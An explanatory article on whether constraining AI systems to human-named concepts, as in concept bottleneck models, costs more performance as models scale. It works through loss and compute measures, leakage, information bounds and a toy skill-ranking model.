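# Whether forcing AI systems to use human concepts costs more as they become more capable

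## What a human-concept constraint is and what the question asks

A human-concept constraint is a design rule that requires an AI system's predictions to pass through concepts that people already have names for. The rule makes the system easier to inspect and correct, but may also make it worse at its task. Researchers disagree about whether that loss grows, holds steady or shrinks as systems become more capable.

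The standard example is the bird classifier in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), which used 11,788 photographs of 200 species and a list of 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. A first network turns the photograph into 112 scores, one per attribute. A single linear layer then predicts the species from these scores alone. An ordinary classifier can learn any function from the image x to the species y, but this one has to compute y = f(g(x)), where g(x) is the vector of attribute scores. The layer of scores is called a concept bottleneck, and the 112 attributes are its concept vocabulary. This design is attractive because a user who sees a wrong score for the beak can overwrite it, which changes the predicted species to match.

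The idea is older than its name. *CHOQOLATE* (2026), a paper on the design, traces it to attribute-based methods from 2009. Those methods needed a person to annotate every example, but models trained on paired images and text have since removed that need. Ordinary networks soon became more accurate than the early versions, and Koh and colleagues say this led to the belief in a trade-off between accuracy and the use of named concepts.

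The unconstrained network misclassified 17.5% of the test photographs of birds. With the bottleneck, the error was 24.0% when the two stages were trained separately and 19.9% when they were trained together, which let the attribute scores shift in whatever way helped to predict the species. The constraint cost is the performance a model loses because it must use a given vocabulary, compared with an otherwise equal model that doesn't have to. Here it was 6.5 percentage points with separate training and 2.4 with joint training.

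On a second task, grading knee x-rays for arthritis, Koh and colleagues' jointly trained bottleneck had a slightly lower error than the unconstrained network (0.418 against 0.441 on the grading scale). The bottleneck used ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Radiologists use the same ten to assign the grade, so the concepts left out little that the grade depended on. In *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 works on bottlenecks, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) give the general condition for avoiding a loss of accuracy, which is that the input must hold no further information about the answer once the concept values are known. Where the condition fails, the model either performs worse or covertly passes the missing information through the bottleneck.

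Each of these figures compares two models of the same size. They show that a constraint can lower performance, but not how the gap changes as models become more capable. A constrained model could trail by seven points at every size, fall further behind with each generation, or catch up.

### Basic terms

Much of the evidence on whether the penalty grows with capability comes from language models, which predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each layer, the model summarises each token and its context in a long list of numbers, called its internal state. The length of this list is the number of dimensions. The output layer computes the prediction from the last of these states.

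Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common estimate is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the network) per token of training text, with extra terms for particular components. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) uses this method. Its largest model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and took about 7.6 × 10²² operations to train on 1.35 trillion tokens.

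Loss is the prediction error that training reduces. For a language model, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, averaged over the text. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats. If two models differ by 0.1 nats, the better one gives the correct token about 10% more probability on a typical prediction.

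A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates loss to the size of the model, the amount of data or the training compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law in each of these, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. A later form, which Madsen and colleagues use, is

L(P, D) = L∞ + A/P^α + B/D^β

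where P is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. L∞ is a floor that no amount of either removes; whatever lies above it is the reducible loss. The returns diminish quickly. In a simpler fit of loss against compute alone, Madsen and colleagues estimate an exponent of 0.060 for ordinary language models, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 13%.

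*What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) points out that it is still unclear why loss follows a power law. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports power laws even for small networks trained on random walks over a graph, when neither the walks nor the graph has power-law structure. Forecasting the constraint cost for models larger than any yet trained therefore means extending a curve that has fit the data so far but that no agreed theory explains.

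A feature is a direction in the internal state that stands for something, such as the text being in French. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, add a causal test: strengthening or suppressing the feature should change the model's behaviour accordingly. They tie the word "feature" to concepts that people can interpret, but they define a concept more widely, as any distinct and reusable unit of information. They stress that a network may use concepts for which humans have no words, and the dispute over growing cost is about these concepts.

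Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated it in very small networks and left open how far the finding generalises to real ones. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates it with three colours in two dimensions, where red, green and blue are arrows of length 1, set 120 degrees apart. If only red is present, the reading along the red arrow is 1 and the readings along the other two are −½. Setting negative readings to zero then recovers the colours exactly. If red and green are both present, each reads only ½. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, call this overlap "interference", and it does little harm as long as few features are active at once. Superposition also means that nobody can list a network's features by going through its units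 one at a time.

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained on another network's internal states. It rewrites each state as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Shi and colleagues contrast it with a probe, a small classifier that tests whether a property somebody named beforehand can be read from the state. The sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary from unlabelled data, so people name the entries, if at all, after training.

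### Three constraints that are easy to confuse

People who talk about making a model "use human concepts" may have quite different requirements in mind, and evidence about one requirement is often mistaken for evidence about another.

The strictest requirement is to name the concepts in advance. The bird classifier does this with 112 attributes. For Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues extracted descriptive tags from millions of documents, merged them into a library of over 33,000 concepts, and placed a layer with one learned direction per concept between the model's last internal state and its output. Both models have to learn their tasks with the vocabulary already in place, so any performance penalty arises during training and appears directly as higher error or loss.

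Naming the concepts after training is a much lighter demand. An ordinary model trains without restriction, a sparse autoencoder decomposes its internal states into a dictionary of features, and people or other models write descriptions of the entries. This leaves the original model unchanged, so its performance drops only if someone runs it on the dictionary's approximate copy of its internal state in place of the real one. Some entries may also be hard to describe, which loss figures don't measure.

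A constraint can also require only sparse or simple structure, without naming concepts at any stage. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights (the strengths of connections between units) forced to zero. In these models, the part of the network needed for a simple task was roughly 16 times smaller than in a dense model of comparable loss. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved both its capability and its interpretability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained individually.

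Barez and colleagues call a list of concepts fixed in advance a semantic constraint and sparsity a structural one, and they expect the two to behave differently. A bottleneck loses accuracy when its vocabulary omits something relevant. Sparsity also reduces accuracy, but they say scaling can recover the loss. This difference is plausible because a sparse model can still learn its own distinctions and is restricted only in how it connects them. Good results from sparse networks are therefore weak evidence that a model can be limited to a list of named concepts with little loss of accuracy.

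### Two opposed expectations

One view is that the constraint hurts performance more as models become more capable. They would make more distinctions that help their predictions but have no name, so a fixed list of concepts would discard more of what they could have used. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, describe the idea behind this view, that humans and machines have partly overlapping sets of concepts. As an example of a machine-only concept, they give move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The move surprised expert players, and Hewitt and colleagues hold that the general idea behind it is still not understood. They expect superhuman systems to widen the gap, since "by definition, we do not yet know how to do what we can't."

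Hewitt and colleagues are concerned with communication between people and machines. Unnamed concepts affect performance only if they are useful for the task and the model can't rebuild them from named ones. Hewitt and colleagues concede that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, though at tiresome length. If so, whether the model can rebuild the unnamed concepts depends largely on what comes after the bottleneck. A linear layer like the bird classifier's can only add up weighted scores. A larger network could combine the scores in more complex ways, but the design would lose some of the simplicity that motivated it.

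The opposite expectation is that the penalty stays constant or shrinks. Based on training runs across three orders of magnitude of compute, Madsen and colleagues, who build such models at Guide Labs, claim that their concept layer brings "a small, fixed scaling offset rather than a growing penalty."

Two separate reasons support this expectation, and the simpler one is size. With a fixed library, the concept layer grows more slowly than the network around it. In their design, it accounts for about 89% of all parameters in a model of 10 million and about 4% at 8 billion, and they project less than 1% for the largest models in use. The layer therefore adds proportionally little to a large model, but this doesn't show whether the concepts in it are sufficient.

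The other reason is that better models may represent human concepts more cleanly. For one of their measures, Madsen and colleagues had a language model judge how well each concept's label matches the words that the concept's direction promotes, and the match improved with compute. Hewitt and colleagues discuss a broader version of this idea, which they call "automatic convergence", and reject it. Its supporters point out that the set of concepts humans and machines share has grown quickly, as models have gone from barely writing a paragraph to writing poetry and code.

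The two expectations conflict less than they seem to, because the shared region can become larger and cleaner while the machine-only region also grows. The performance lost to the constraint depends on how much performance comes from the machine-only region, and measuring how neatly a model represents the named concepts is not enough to determine that.

### Conditions that change the question

The effect of the constraint depends heavily on whether its vocabulary can grow. The bird classifier's vocabulary is fixed before training, and the expectation that the constraint becomes a greater drawback as systems become more capable is about vocabularies of this kind. An extensible vocabulary can add new concepts and names for them. Hewitt and colleagues argue for this approach, in which people coin new words for machine concepts and learn what they mean. With such a vocabulary, a missing concept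 is a temporary defect. The difficulty then lies partly in finding and naming concepts, and in whether people can understand them at all.

Whether information can bypass the named concepts matters just as much. Steerling-8B has about three unnamed learned concepts for every named one, plus a residual channel that carries whatever the concepts do not capture to the output. A model with a wide enough bypass could perform as well as an unconstrained one at any size, and we could then infer little about the vocabulary of named concepts from its performance.

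Even a bottleneck with no visible bypass may let through information beyond the concepts. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the attributes that a human annotator had recorded for each of the bird photographs, without the photographs themselves. The best classifier identified the species 37.5% of the time. Reported accuracy is 70% or more for widely used concept bottleneck models, and about 80% for the jointly trained model of Koh and colleagues.

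Some of that difference has legitimate causes. Each picture had a single annotator, who made mistakes, and a network can detect shades of an attribute that a yes-or-no label loses, so Saralajew and colleagues treat their figure as the middle of a plausible range and not as a ceiling. Their further tests still traced much of the extra accuracy to leakage, which is information about the species that the attribute scores carry beyond what the attribute names mean. Leakage could make the accuracy lost to the constraint look much smaller than it is. Against an unconstrained accuracy of 82.5%, the joint bottleneck appears to lose about 2 points, while a bottleneck that transmitted only what the annotators wrote down would lose about 45.

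The answer also depends on the unit of measurement, because a gap that stays constant in nats can still correspond to a growing multiple of training compute.

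## How the cost is measured, and why the measures can disagree about growth

At a single model size, the unit used to compare a constrained model with the same model without the constraint hardly matters, because every unit shows some loss of performance. The choice matters when comparing models of different sizes, because the loss may grow with size in one unit but not in another.

### Five measures of the cost

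For language models, the most direct measure is the loss gap. If L_c(C) is the loss of a constrained model after training with compute C, and L_u(C) is the loss of an unconstrained model with the same compute, the gap in nats is

d(C) = L_c(C) − L_u(C)

The average losses are comparable only if both models are tested on the same text and divide it into tokens in the same way. Even then, the compute needed to reduce loss by 0.05 nats varies. A small model trained with little compute can achieve that with a little more, but a model close to the lowest loss its scaling curve predicts may need many times the compute it has already used.

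Dividing the gap by the reducible loss allows for this and gives the measure d(C)/r(C), where r(C) = L_u(C) − L∞. Nobody can observe L∞, so researchers estimate it by fitting a curve. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) list several estimates in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Two fits to the same data, from the "Chinchilla" scaling experiments of 2022, put L∞ at 1.69 and 1.8 nats. For a model with a loss of 2.0 nats, a gap of 0.05 nats is 16% of the reducible loss with the lower estimate and 25% with the higher one.

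Some work on sparse autoencoders divides the added loss by a much larger number, the rise in loss when the internal state is set to zero. That rise is so large that even a poor approximation scores well. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports a dictionary for GPT-4 that scored 98.2% on this scale, but inserting it raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

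A benchmark gap is the difference between two models' test scores in percentage points. It is easy to understand, but its size depends on how high the models score. Suppose a constraint always lowers the log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers) by 0.3. When the unconstrained model scores 50%, the constrained one scores 7.4 points lower. The gap is 1.6 points when the unconstrained model reaches 95%, and 0.3 at 99%. The constraint's effect seems to vanish, although the change in log-odds is the same throughout. If we count errors instead, the effect seems to grow, because the constrained model makes 15% more errors than the unconstrained one at the 50% level, but about a third more at 95% and 99%. Ratings from head-to-head games, as in chess, have no upper limit like the 100% on a benchmark.

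The compute-equivalent cost is the constrained model's compute divided by the compute that an unconstrained model would need for the same loss:

k(C) = C / C_u, where L_u(C_u) = L_c(C)

A cost of 2 means that an unconstrained model could have reached the same loss with half the compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) applies the idea in reverse to measure the benefit of enhancements added after training. It uses published results to compare a smaller model with the enhancement to a larger one without it, preferably of the same architecture, and calculates the gain from the difference in training compute. Gundlach and colleagues turn this single number into a function of compute, which is needed to tell whether the cost grows. The measure takes a lot of compute because it requires a whole curve of unconstrained models. It can also be undefined,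 since a design whose performance levels off never reaches some losses at any compute.

Completeness scores apply to a model that has already been trained. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, define completeness as

(accuracy from the concept scores alone − chance) / (accuracy of the full model − chance)

To compute the top line, they cut the network at an intermediate layer and keep only the concept scores of its internal state. They then train a small network to rebuild the state from those scores, feed the result into the model's remaining layers and measure the accuracy. An overall score of 1 means the concepts contain all the information the model's accuracy depends on, and 0 means the accuracy is no better than guessing.

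In their example of a very incomplete list of concepts, the model answers yes when an odd number of random yes-or-no properties hold. Someone who knows all the properties can predict every answer, but someone who knows all but one can only guess, so the score falls from 1 to 0. The share of relevant concepts that a vocabulary covers is therefore a poor guide to the share of performance it preserves.

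For the bird photographs, where chance is 0.5% because there are 200 species, the same ratio is 97% for Koh and colleagues' jointly trained bottleneck and 92% for the separately trained one. It is 45% for the attributes as annotators recorded them, using the best classifier of Saralajew and colleagues. The ratio therefore includes leakage. Yeh and colleagues similarly argue that if a set of concepts scores very high but makes no sense to people, the model may be basing its decisions on other concepts that are hard to explain.

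The score also depends on how well the small network learns to rebuild the state. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) criticises this step for the time it takes. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, prove that the error in rebuilding the state sets an upper limit on incompleteness. A small error therefore keeps incompleteness low, but a large one doesn't necessarily make it high, because the error may be in parts of the state that the output never uses. The score is also measured on a model that was free to learn its own concepts. A model trained with the vocabulary in place might learn to use the named concepts better, so low completeness doesn't directly measure the cost of training with that vocabulary.

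### A constant gap in nats is a growing compute cost

Suppose that the reducible loss of unconstrained models follows a power law, r(C) = A·C^(−a), and that the constraint adds the same d nats at every scale. An unconstrained model with k times less compute has a reducible loss of A·(C/k)^(−a), which equals r·k^a. It matches the constrained model when r·k^a = r + d, so the compute-equivalent cost is

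k = (1 + d/r)^(1/a)

As models improve, r falls while d stays the same, so k rises, because each further nat takes more compute to gain.

A numerical example uses a = 0.15, close to the 0.154 that Gundlach and colleagues quote from the Chinchilla experiments, with d = 0.05 and r = 1 at the start. The reverse case fixes the compute ratio at 1.4 and solves for the gap, r·(1.4^a − 1), which is about 5.2% of the reducible loss.

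| Compute relative to the start | Reducible loss (nats) | Compute cost if the gap stays at 0.05 nats | Gap if the compute cost stays at 1.4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.4 times | 0.052 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 2.4 times | 0.018 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.13 | 9.3 times | 0.0065 nats |

In the third column, the cost looks fixed when measured by the loss gap but grows when measured in compute. In the fourth, the compute cost is fixed and the loss gap shrinks to an eighth of its original size. Measuring the gap as a share of reducible loss agrees with the compute measure about the direction. That share rises from 5% to 40% in the third column and doesn't change in the fourth.

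The ninefold compute penalty would build up slowly. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, a millionfold rise would take almost ten years, and over that time the constrained model's lag behind an unconstrained one would grow from about three months to about nineteen.

The result also depends on the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues obtained 0.093 in their own experiments, and a replication they cite found values from 0.092 to 0.106. With a = 0.093, the constant gap corresponds to 1.7 times the compute at the start, 2.7 times after the thousandfold rise and 6.0 times after the millionfold one. This multiple still grows, but it starts higher and grows more slowly than with the previous exponent.

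One can also reverse the comparison and calculate how much compute a constrained model needs to match an unconstrained one. With a constant gap and a = 0.15, it needs 1.4 times as much at the start, 2.8 times as much after compute has risen a thousandfold, and 29 times as much after a millionfold rise. Once compute has risen by a factor of about 470 million, the unconstrained model's reducible loss has fallen to 0.05 nats, which the constrained model can't match with any amount of compute. The two methods agree closely while the gap is a small part of the reducible loss, but diverge as it becomes a larger part.

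The phrase "fixed tax" comes from *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), which bases it on nearly parallel lines in plots of log loss against log compute. Parallel lines mean that the constrained model's loss is higher by a constant percentage. If loss had no floor, the constrained model would need a constant multiple of the compute to reach the same loss. If loss has a floor, total loss eventually levels off, so the constant percentage approaches a constant number of nats and the multiple grows. Loss curves with and without a floor can look the same over the range of an experiment, yet imply very different compute requirements for much larger models.

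Something close to the constant-gap case has already occurred with a change of architecture. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers, the standard design for language models, and LSTMs, the design they replaced, with between 1.6 and 29 million parameters. Reducible loss fell with an exponent of 0.093 for the transformers and 0.067 for the LSTMs. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a reducible loss of 3.4 nats, and 29 times to reach 2.5 nats. Their fitted curves put the loss gap at about 0.56 nats for 10¹⁶ operations, 0.64 for 10¹⁹ and 0.56 again for 10²². At the same three points, the LSTM needs about 7, 50 and 340 times the transformer's compute to match its loss, so the loss gap alone would barely show that the LSTM was falling behind. The values for the two larger budgets are extrapolations well beyond the experiments.

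Other design changes resemble the mirror case. When Gundlach and colleagues replaced four later refinements of the transformer with their older versions, the exponent hardly changed (0.089 against 0.093), and they treat the extra compute the older versions need as roughly constant. A concept vocabulary could behave either way, and the power laws alone don't determine which.

A theoretical argument supports taking the constant gap seriously. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, analyse a very simple language model that predicts each word from the one before it. The information has to pass through a bottleneck of fixed width, in which every word has a random code. They measure the excess loss as a share of the unrestricted version's improvement over a model with all its weights at zero. One part of this share comes from limited data and shrinks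 as the training text grows. Another comes from the bottleneck, and no amount of text removes it while the bottleneck is narrower than the vocabulary. Their formulas closely matched experiments on two collections of real text. The result makes a persistent gap plausible for a bottleneck that stays the same size while everything around it improves. It can't be used to estimate how large the gap would be for named concepts, because the codes in this model are random and its loss is a squared error.

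### What a fair comparison needs

A 1.4-fold increase in required compute is small compared with many other differences between models, so a comparison has to exclude those differences, including training data. Gundlach and colleagues cite evidence that most older web datasets are within a factor of three of one another in compute efficiency, and the makers of one newer dataset claim a tenfold gain. Comparing a constrained model with another developer's model of similar size therefore reveals little about the constraint.

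The two models also need the same backbone, meaning the network around the concept layer, and equally careful tuning. Gundlach and colleagues trained a small LSTM with and without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Its loss was 6.5 nats with the published dropout settings and 5.9 without dropout. That difference of 0.6 nats is twelve times the 0.05 nats in the example above. They tested eight learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights) at each of eleven model widths, separately for each design, and still caution that better settings might narrow the gaps they measured. A new concept layer has probably had less tuning than a standard transformer, which would make the constraint appear to hurt performance more than it does.

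Each constrained model needs an unconstrained twin of the same size, and the twins must all be the same kind of model. Gundlach and colleagues show why the choice of reference matters, using transformers that activate only part of their network for each token. The efficiency advantage of successive models of this kind grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of two when measured against ordinary transformers. Similarly, if researchers compared a constrained model on an old backbone with each year's best unconstrained model, the cost of the constraint would seem to rise even if the model's vocabulary did no additional harm.

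The compute used to label concepts should also be counted. The formula of Madsen and colleagues covers the backbone and the concept layer, including scoring every token against the whole library, but not the annotator model that labelled over a trillion tokens beforehand. How much this matters depends on the annotator's size. Running a model over text takes about a third as many operations per token as training it, so an annotator with 1 billion parameters would add about 4% to the compute for training an 8-billion-parameter model on the same text. For a 10-million-parameter model, labelling would take 33 times as much compute as training. If all the labelling compute were included in every run, the measured overhead would fall steeply with model size for reasons unrelated to the vocabulary. Several models can share one labelled corpus, so it is more informative to report this compute separately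 than to include it in the scaling curve or leave it out.

The sizes must also cover a wide range, because a trend seen over a narrow range can reverse outside it. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on larger models and less on data, whereas the Chinchilla experiments favoured increasing both equally. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the Chinchilla rule saves compute 1.75-fold for models on the scale of GPT-2 and 4-fold on the scale of PaLM, a much larger model from 2022. But Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the difference between the rules first narrows with scale, within the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested, and widens only later. Extrapolating from that early range alone would have led to the wrong prediction that the difference would disappear.

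Extrapolation adds more uncertainty. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, their estimate of the total efficiency gain by 2023 ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, around a central value of 3,360. Their curves fit the measured points very well, so a good fit does little to reduce this uncertainty.

Finally, the test tasks must be hard enough to show a difference between the two models. *XLGoBench* (2026), which compares how well models solve the same algorithmic problems in different languages, found accuracy near 100% in every language on simple problems and gaps only at intermediate complexity. Tests can also be too hard for small models, which may score near chance with or without a constraint. Guessing alone would score about 35% on the average that Ismail and colleagues report, which covers five multiple-choice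 tests.

### Small average gaps can hide large gaps on rare tasks

Even a fair comparison of average loss can miss a serious drop in performance. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a concept that the vocabulary lacks, and the constraint raises the loss on those tokens by 5 nats. The constrained model then gives the correct token about 1/150 as much probability in those cases, but its average loss rises by only 0.0005 nats. That is a hundredth of the gap in the earlier example, and differences between training runs could easily hide it. The missing concepts may well be rare, because a vocabulary compiled from common descriptions of text is more likely to omit what seldom occurs.

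Recent experiments confirm that models with the same average loss can perform differently on rare material. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) inserted artificial tasks into training text at controlled frequencies and compared models of different sizes at the same general loss. When a task made up between 2.4 and 24 parts per million of the text, performance on it followed roughly the same path in models of all sizes. At 0.24 parts per million, larger models did better on the task than smaller ones at the same general loss, and the smaller models stopped improving on it one after another, each at a different level.

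*LongTail-Swap* (2025) measures a similar effect with tests of word knowledge. The difference between the best and worst models was up to 3.8 times as large on the rarest words as on the most frequent ones. A benchmark of common words would therefore have greatly understated how much these models differed.

A gap of this kind can also persist as models grow. *GRAFT* (2026) examines a family of language models that generate text by refining random noise. In 1,000 samples from each model size, the frequencies of common words closely matched those in human writing, but rare words appeared too seldom. The shortage in the rarest group of words was the same at 652 million parameters as at 105 million. A standard quality measure scores generated text by the probability GPT-2 assigns to it. Because GPT-2 assigns low probability to rare words, text with too few of them can score better. Translation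 was largely unaffected because the models could copy rare words from the source text.

These experiments varied model size or architecture, not the concept vocabulary, so they don't establish that bottlenecks have the same weakness. But their methods would be easy to adapt. Researchers could add the same rare tasks to the training text of a constrained model and its unconstrained twin, including some tasks that depend on concepts outside the library. They could then compare the two models at equal average loss, and repeat the comparison at several sizes. If the constrained model lagged only on the tasks outside the library, and fell further behind at each larger size, the cost would be growing even though the average gap stayed constant.

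## Why a fixed vocabulary might cost more as models improve

A fixed vocabulary can set a lower limit on a model's loss that no amount of training removes. If an unconstrained model can go below that limit, it will eventually reach a lower loss than the constrained model, however close the two are at first. This is the main theoretical reason to expect the gap to grow as models improve. The argument applies only to the eventual gap. How the gap changes before then depends on which useful distinctions the vocabulary lacks and when models would otherwise have learned them.

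### The information bound

Let X be the input, Y the answer and C the concept values that the model computes from X. For a language model, X is the text so far and Y is the next token. The lowest average loss that any model can reach from X is the conditional entropy H(Y|X), which is the uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. A model whose predictions depend only on the concept values can do no better than H(Y|C). Since the model computes C from X, someone who knows X learns nothing more from C, and H(Y|X) equals H(Y|X,C). The difference between the two lowest losses is therefore

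H(Y|C) − H(Y|X) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|X,C) = I(Y;X|C)

The last term is the conditional mutual information, which is the information X adds about Y once C is known. It is never negative, and it is zero when the concepts contain all the information in the input that is relevant to the answer. Suppose a bird's attributes narrow it down to two equally likely species, and the photograph shows which one it is. Using only the attributes then loses ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, of information on each such photograph. If a tenth of all photographs are like this and no information is lost on the rest, I(Y;X|C) is about 0.069 nats.

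A real model's loss is its lower limit plus an excess that further training could remove. If e_c and e_u are the excesses of the constrained and unconstrained models, the gap between their losses is I(Y;X|C) + e_c − e_u. This gap tends to I(Y;X|C) as both excesses vanish, but it needn't rise at every step. If the constrained model learns more slowly at first, the gap starts above that limit and then shrinks. If the named concepts help the constrained model learn from little data, it may start with a lower loss than the unconstrained one, which is one possible reason the bottleneck did slightly better on the knee x-rays.

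Even if the penalty for a fixed vocabulary approaches a finite limit in nats, the penalty measured in compute has no such limit. An unconstrained model needs only a fixed amount of compute to get below the lowest loss the constrained model can approach, so the compute penalty eventually grows at least in proportion to the constrained model's budget.

Estimates of the two lower limits on loss would test the argument directly, but the available fits are too uncertain. For language models that predict one token at a time, Madsen and colleagues estimate a limit of 1.86 nats without the concept layer and 1.19 with it (90% interval 0.49 to 1.59). According to the bound, adding the layer can't lower the limit, all else being equal. Madsen and colleagues suspect that the concept library, which makes up most of their smallest models, raises those models' loss and makes the fitted curve too steep.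 The true limits could also be the same, because unnamed concepts and the residual channel bypass the named concepts.

### The number of concepts is not the obstacle

The concept library of Madsen and colleagues has 33,732 entries, while their models choose among 100,281 tokens. The shorter list can still distinguish every token because concepts can be active together, and even two active concepts allow 569 million combinations. If 32 are active at each token, the combinations can carry about 360 bits, whereas naming one token takes about 17. A prediction gives a probability to every token rather than picking one, but 360 bits are enough to list about 20 candidates in order of likelihood.

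A code can use all of this capacity only if any combination can stand for any message. Named concepts don't allow this, because the concept for French cooking has to be active when the text is about French cooking and inactive when it isn't. (Leakage breaks this rule.) The bird attributes show how much capacity can go unused. Identifying one of 200 species takes fewer than 8 bits, and the 112 yes-or-no answers could carry 112, yet even the best classifier that Saralajew and colleagues trained on the annotators' answers was usually wrong.

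I(Y;X|C) depends on which distinctions the vocabulary can express. Adding a single name that resolves a common ambiguity would lower it, but adding a thousand names for things the vocabulary already distinguishes would leave it unchanged.

### A toy model of ranked skills

To predict how the cost grows, we need to know how useful each missing distinction is and when an unconstrained model would learn it. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) offer a simple answer to both in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They propose that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, each of which it has either learned or not. In their model, networks learn the most useful skills first, and larger networks learn more of them.

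"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" assumes that the share of predictions needing the skill at rank k is proportional to k^(−(α+1)), and that each skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the predictions that need it. After a model has learned n skills, the remaining loss is the sum over the skills it still lacks, which is proportional to n^(−α). The average loss therefore falls smoothly even though the model learns each skill all at once. For Pythia, a family of openly available language models, the paper reports an exponent of 0.083 for loss against model size, excluding the largest model because it departed from the trend.

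For a rough calculation, let the loss left after n skills be n^(−0.1), in units where it is 1 after the first skill. Suppose also that each skill needs its own named concept and that the vocabulary covers exactly the first 33,732. Up to that point the constraint costs nothing. After it, the constrained model makes no further progress, and the cost is

33,732^(−0.1) − n^(−0.1)

This is about 0.10 when the unconstrained model has learned a million skills and 0.23 at a billion. It never exceeds about 0.35. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a constrained model with room for a billion skills performs no better than an unconstrained one about 30,000 times smaller.

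A real vocabulary would probably miss some common skills and include some rare ones. Whichever skills have names, when the unconstrained model improves by learning more skills, the constrained model misses the gains from unnamed ones. The table compares the sharp cutoff with two other patterns. In one, two thirds of the skills have names at every rank. In the other, the named share falls with rank k as k^(−0.05), from all skills at the top of the list to half at rank one million and about a third at rank one billion. For simplicity, the constrained model doesn't use the room it saves to learn more named skills.

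| Skills learned by the unconstrained model | Cost if only the first 33,732 have names | Cost if two thirds have names at every rank | Cost if the named share falls with rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 33,732 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 1 million | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 1 billion | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| No limit | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The three patterns end at nearly the same cost, but the cost rises later in some than in others. Between a million and a billion skills, it rises by 0.13 with the sharp cutoff, 0.07 with the falling share and only 0.04 with the constant share. Small experiments could therefore mislead in either direction. They would show no cost at all before the vocabulary ran out if the cutoff were sharp. With a constant share, most of the final cost would appear early, and the slow growth afterwards could be mistaken for a fixed offset.

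Even a constant share of unnamed skills implies a large penalty in model size. The constrained model's loss never falls below a third of its initial value, a level an unconstrained model reaches with 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, skills. The penalty depends heavily on the share of skills that are unnamed. If only 1% of the skills at each rank had no name, the unconstrained model would need 10²⁰ skills to pass the constrained model's limit.

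If each skill needs its own name, a fixed list can't keep naming the same share of skills indefinitely. A list of 33,732 names that covers two thirds of skills runs out at about rank 51,000, and after that the penalty grows as it does after a sharp cutoff. The two gentler patterns can continue only if one concept applies to many skills, either because it is broad or because it combines with others.

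### Whether models learn discrete skills

Michaud and colleagues first tested their account on artificial data built to fit it. They trained small networks on 500 puzzles. In each one, the network had to determine whether the number of ones among three particular digits in a string of 100 was odd or even. Some puzzles appeared much more often than others. The networks learned each puzzle suddenly, roughly in order from most to least common, while the average loss fell smoothly as a power law.

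The pattern is less clear in real text. Across Pythia models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, the loss on some tokens fell abruptly at one model size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. Perhaps each of those tokens depends on many skills, or perhaps the models don't learn in discrete steps. Michaud and colleagues say their assumption that models learn in discrete steps is probably their riskiest.

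Later work partly supports the idea. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that the average loss can hide sudden improvements on groups of examples, and that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. The second finding complicates ranking skills by frequency alone, because a model may have to learn a rare skill early if common ones depend on it.

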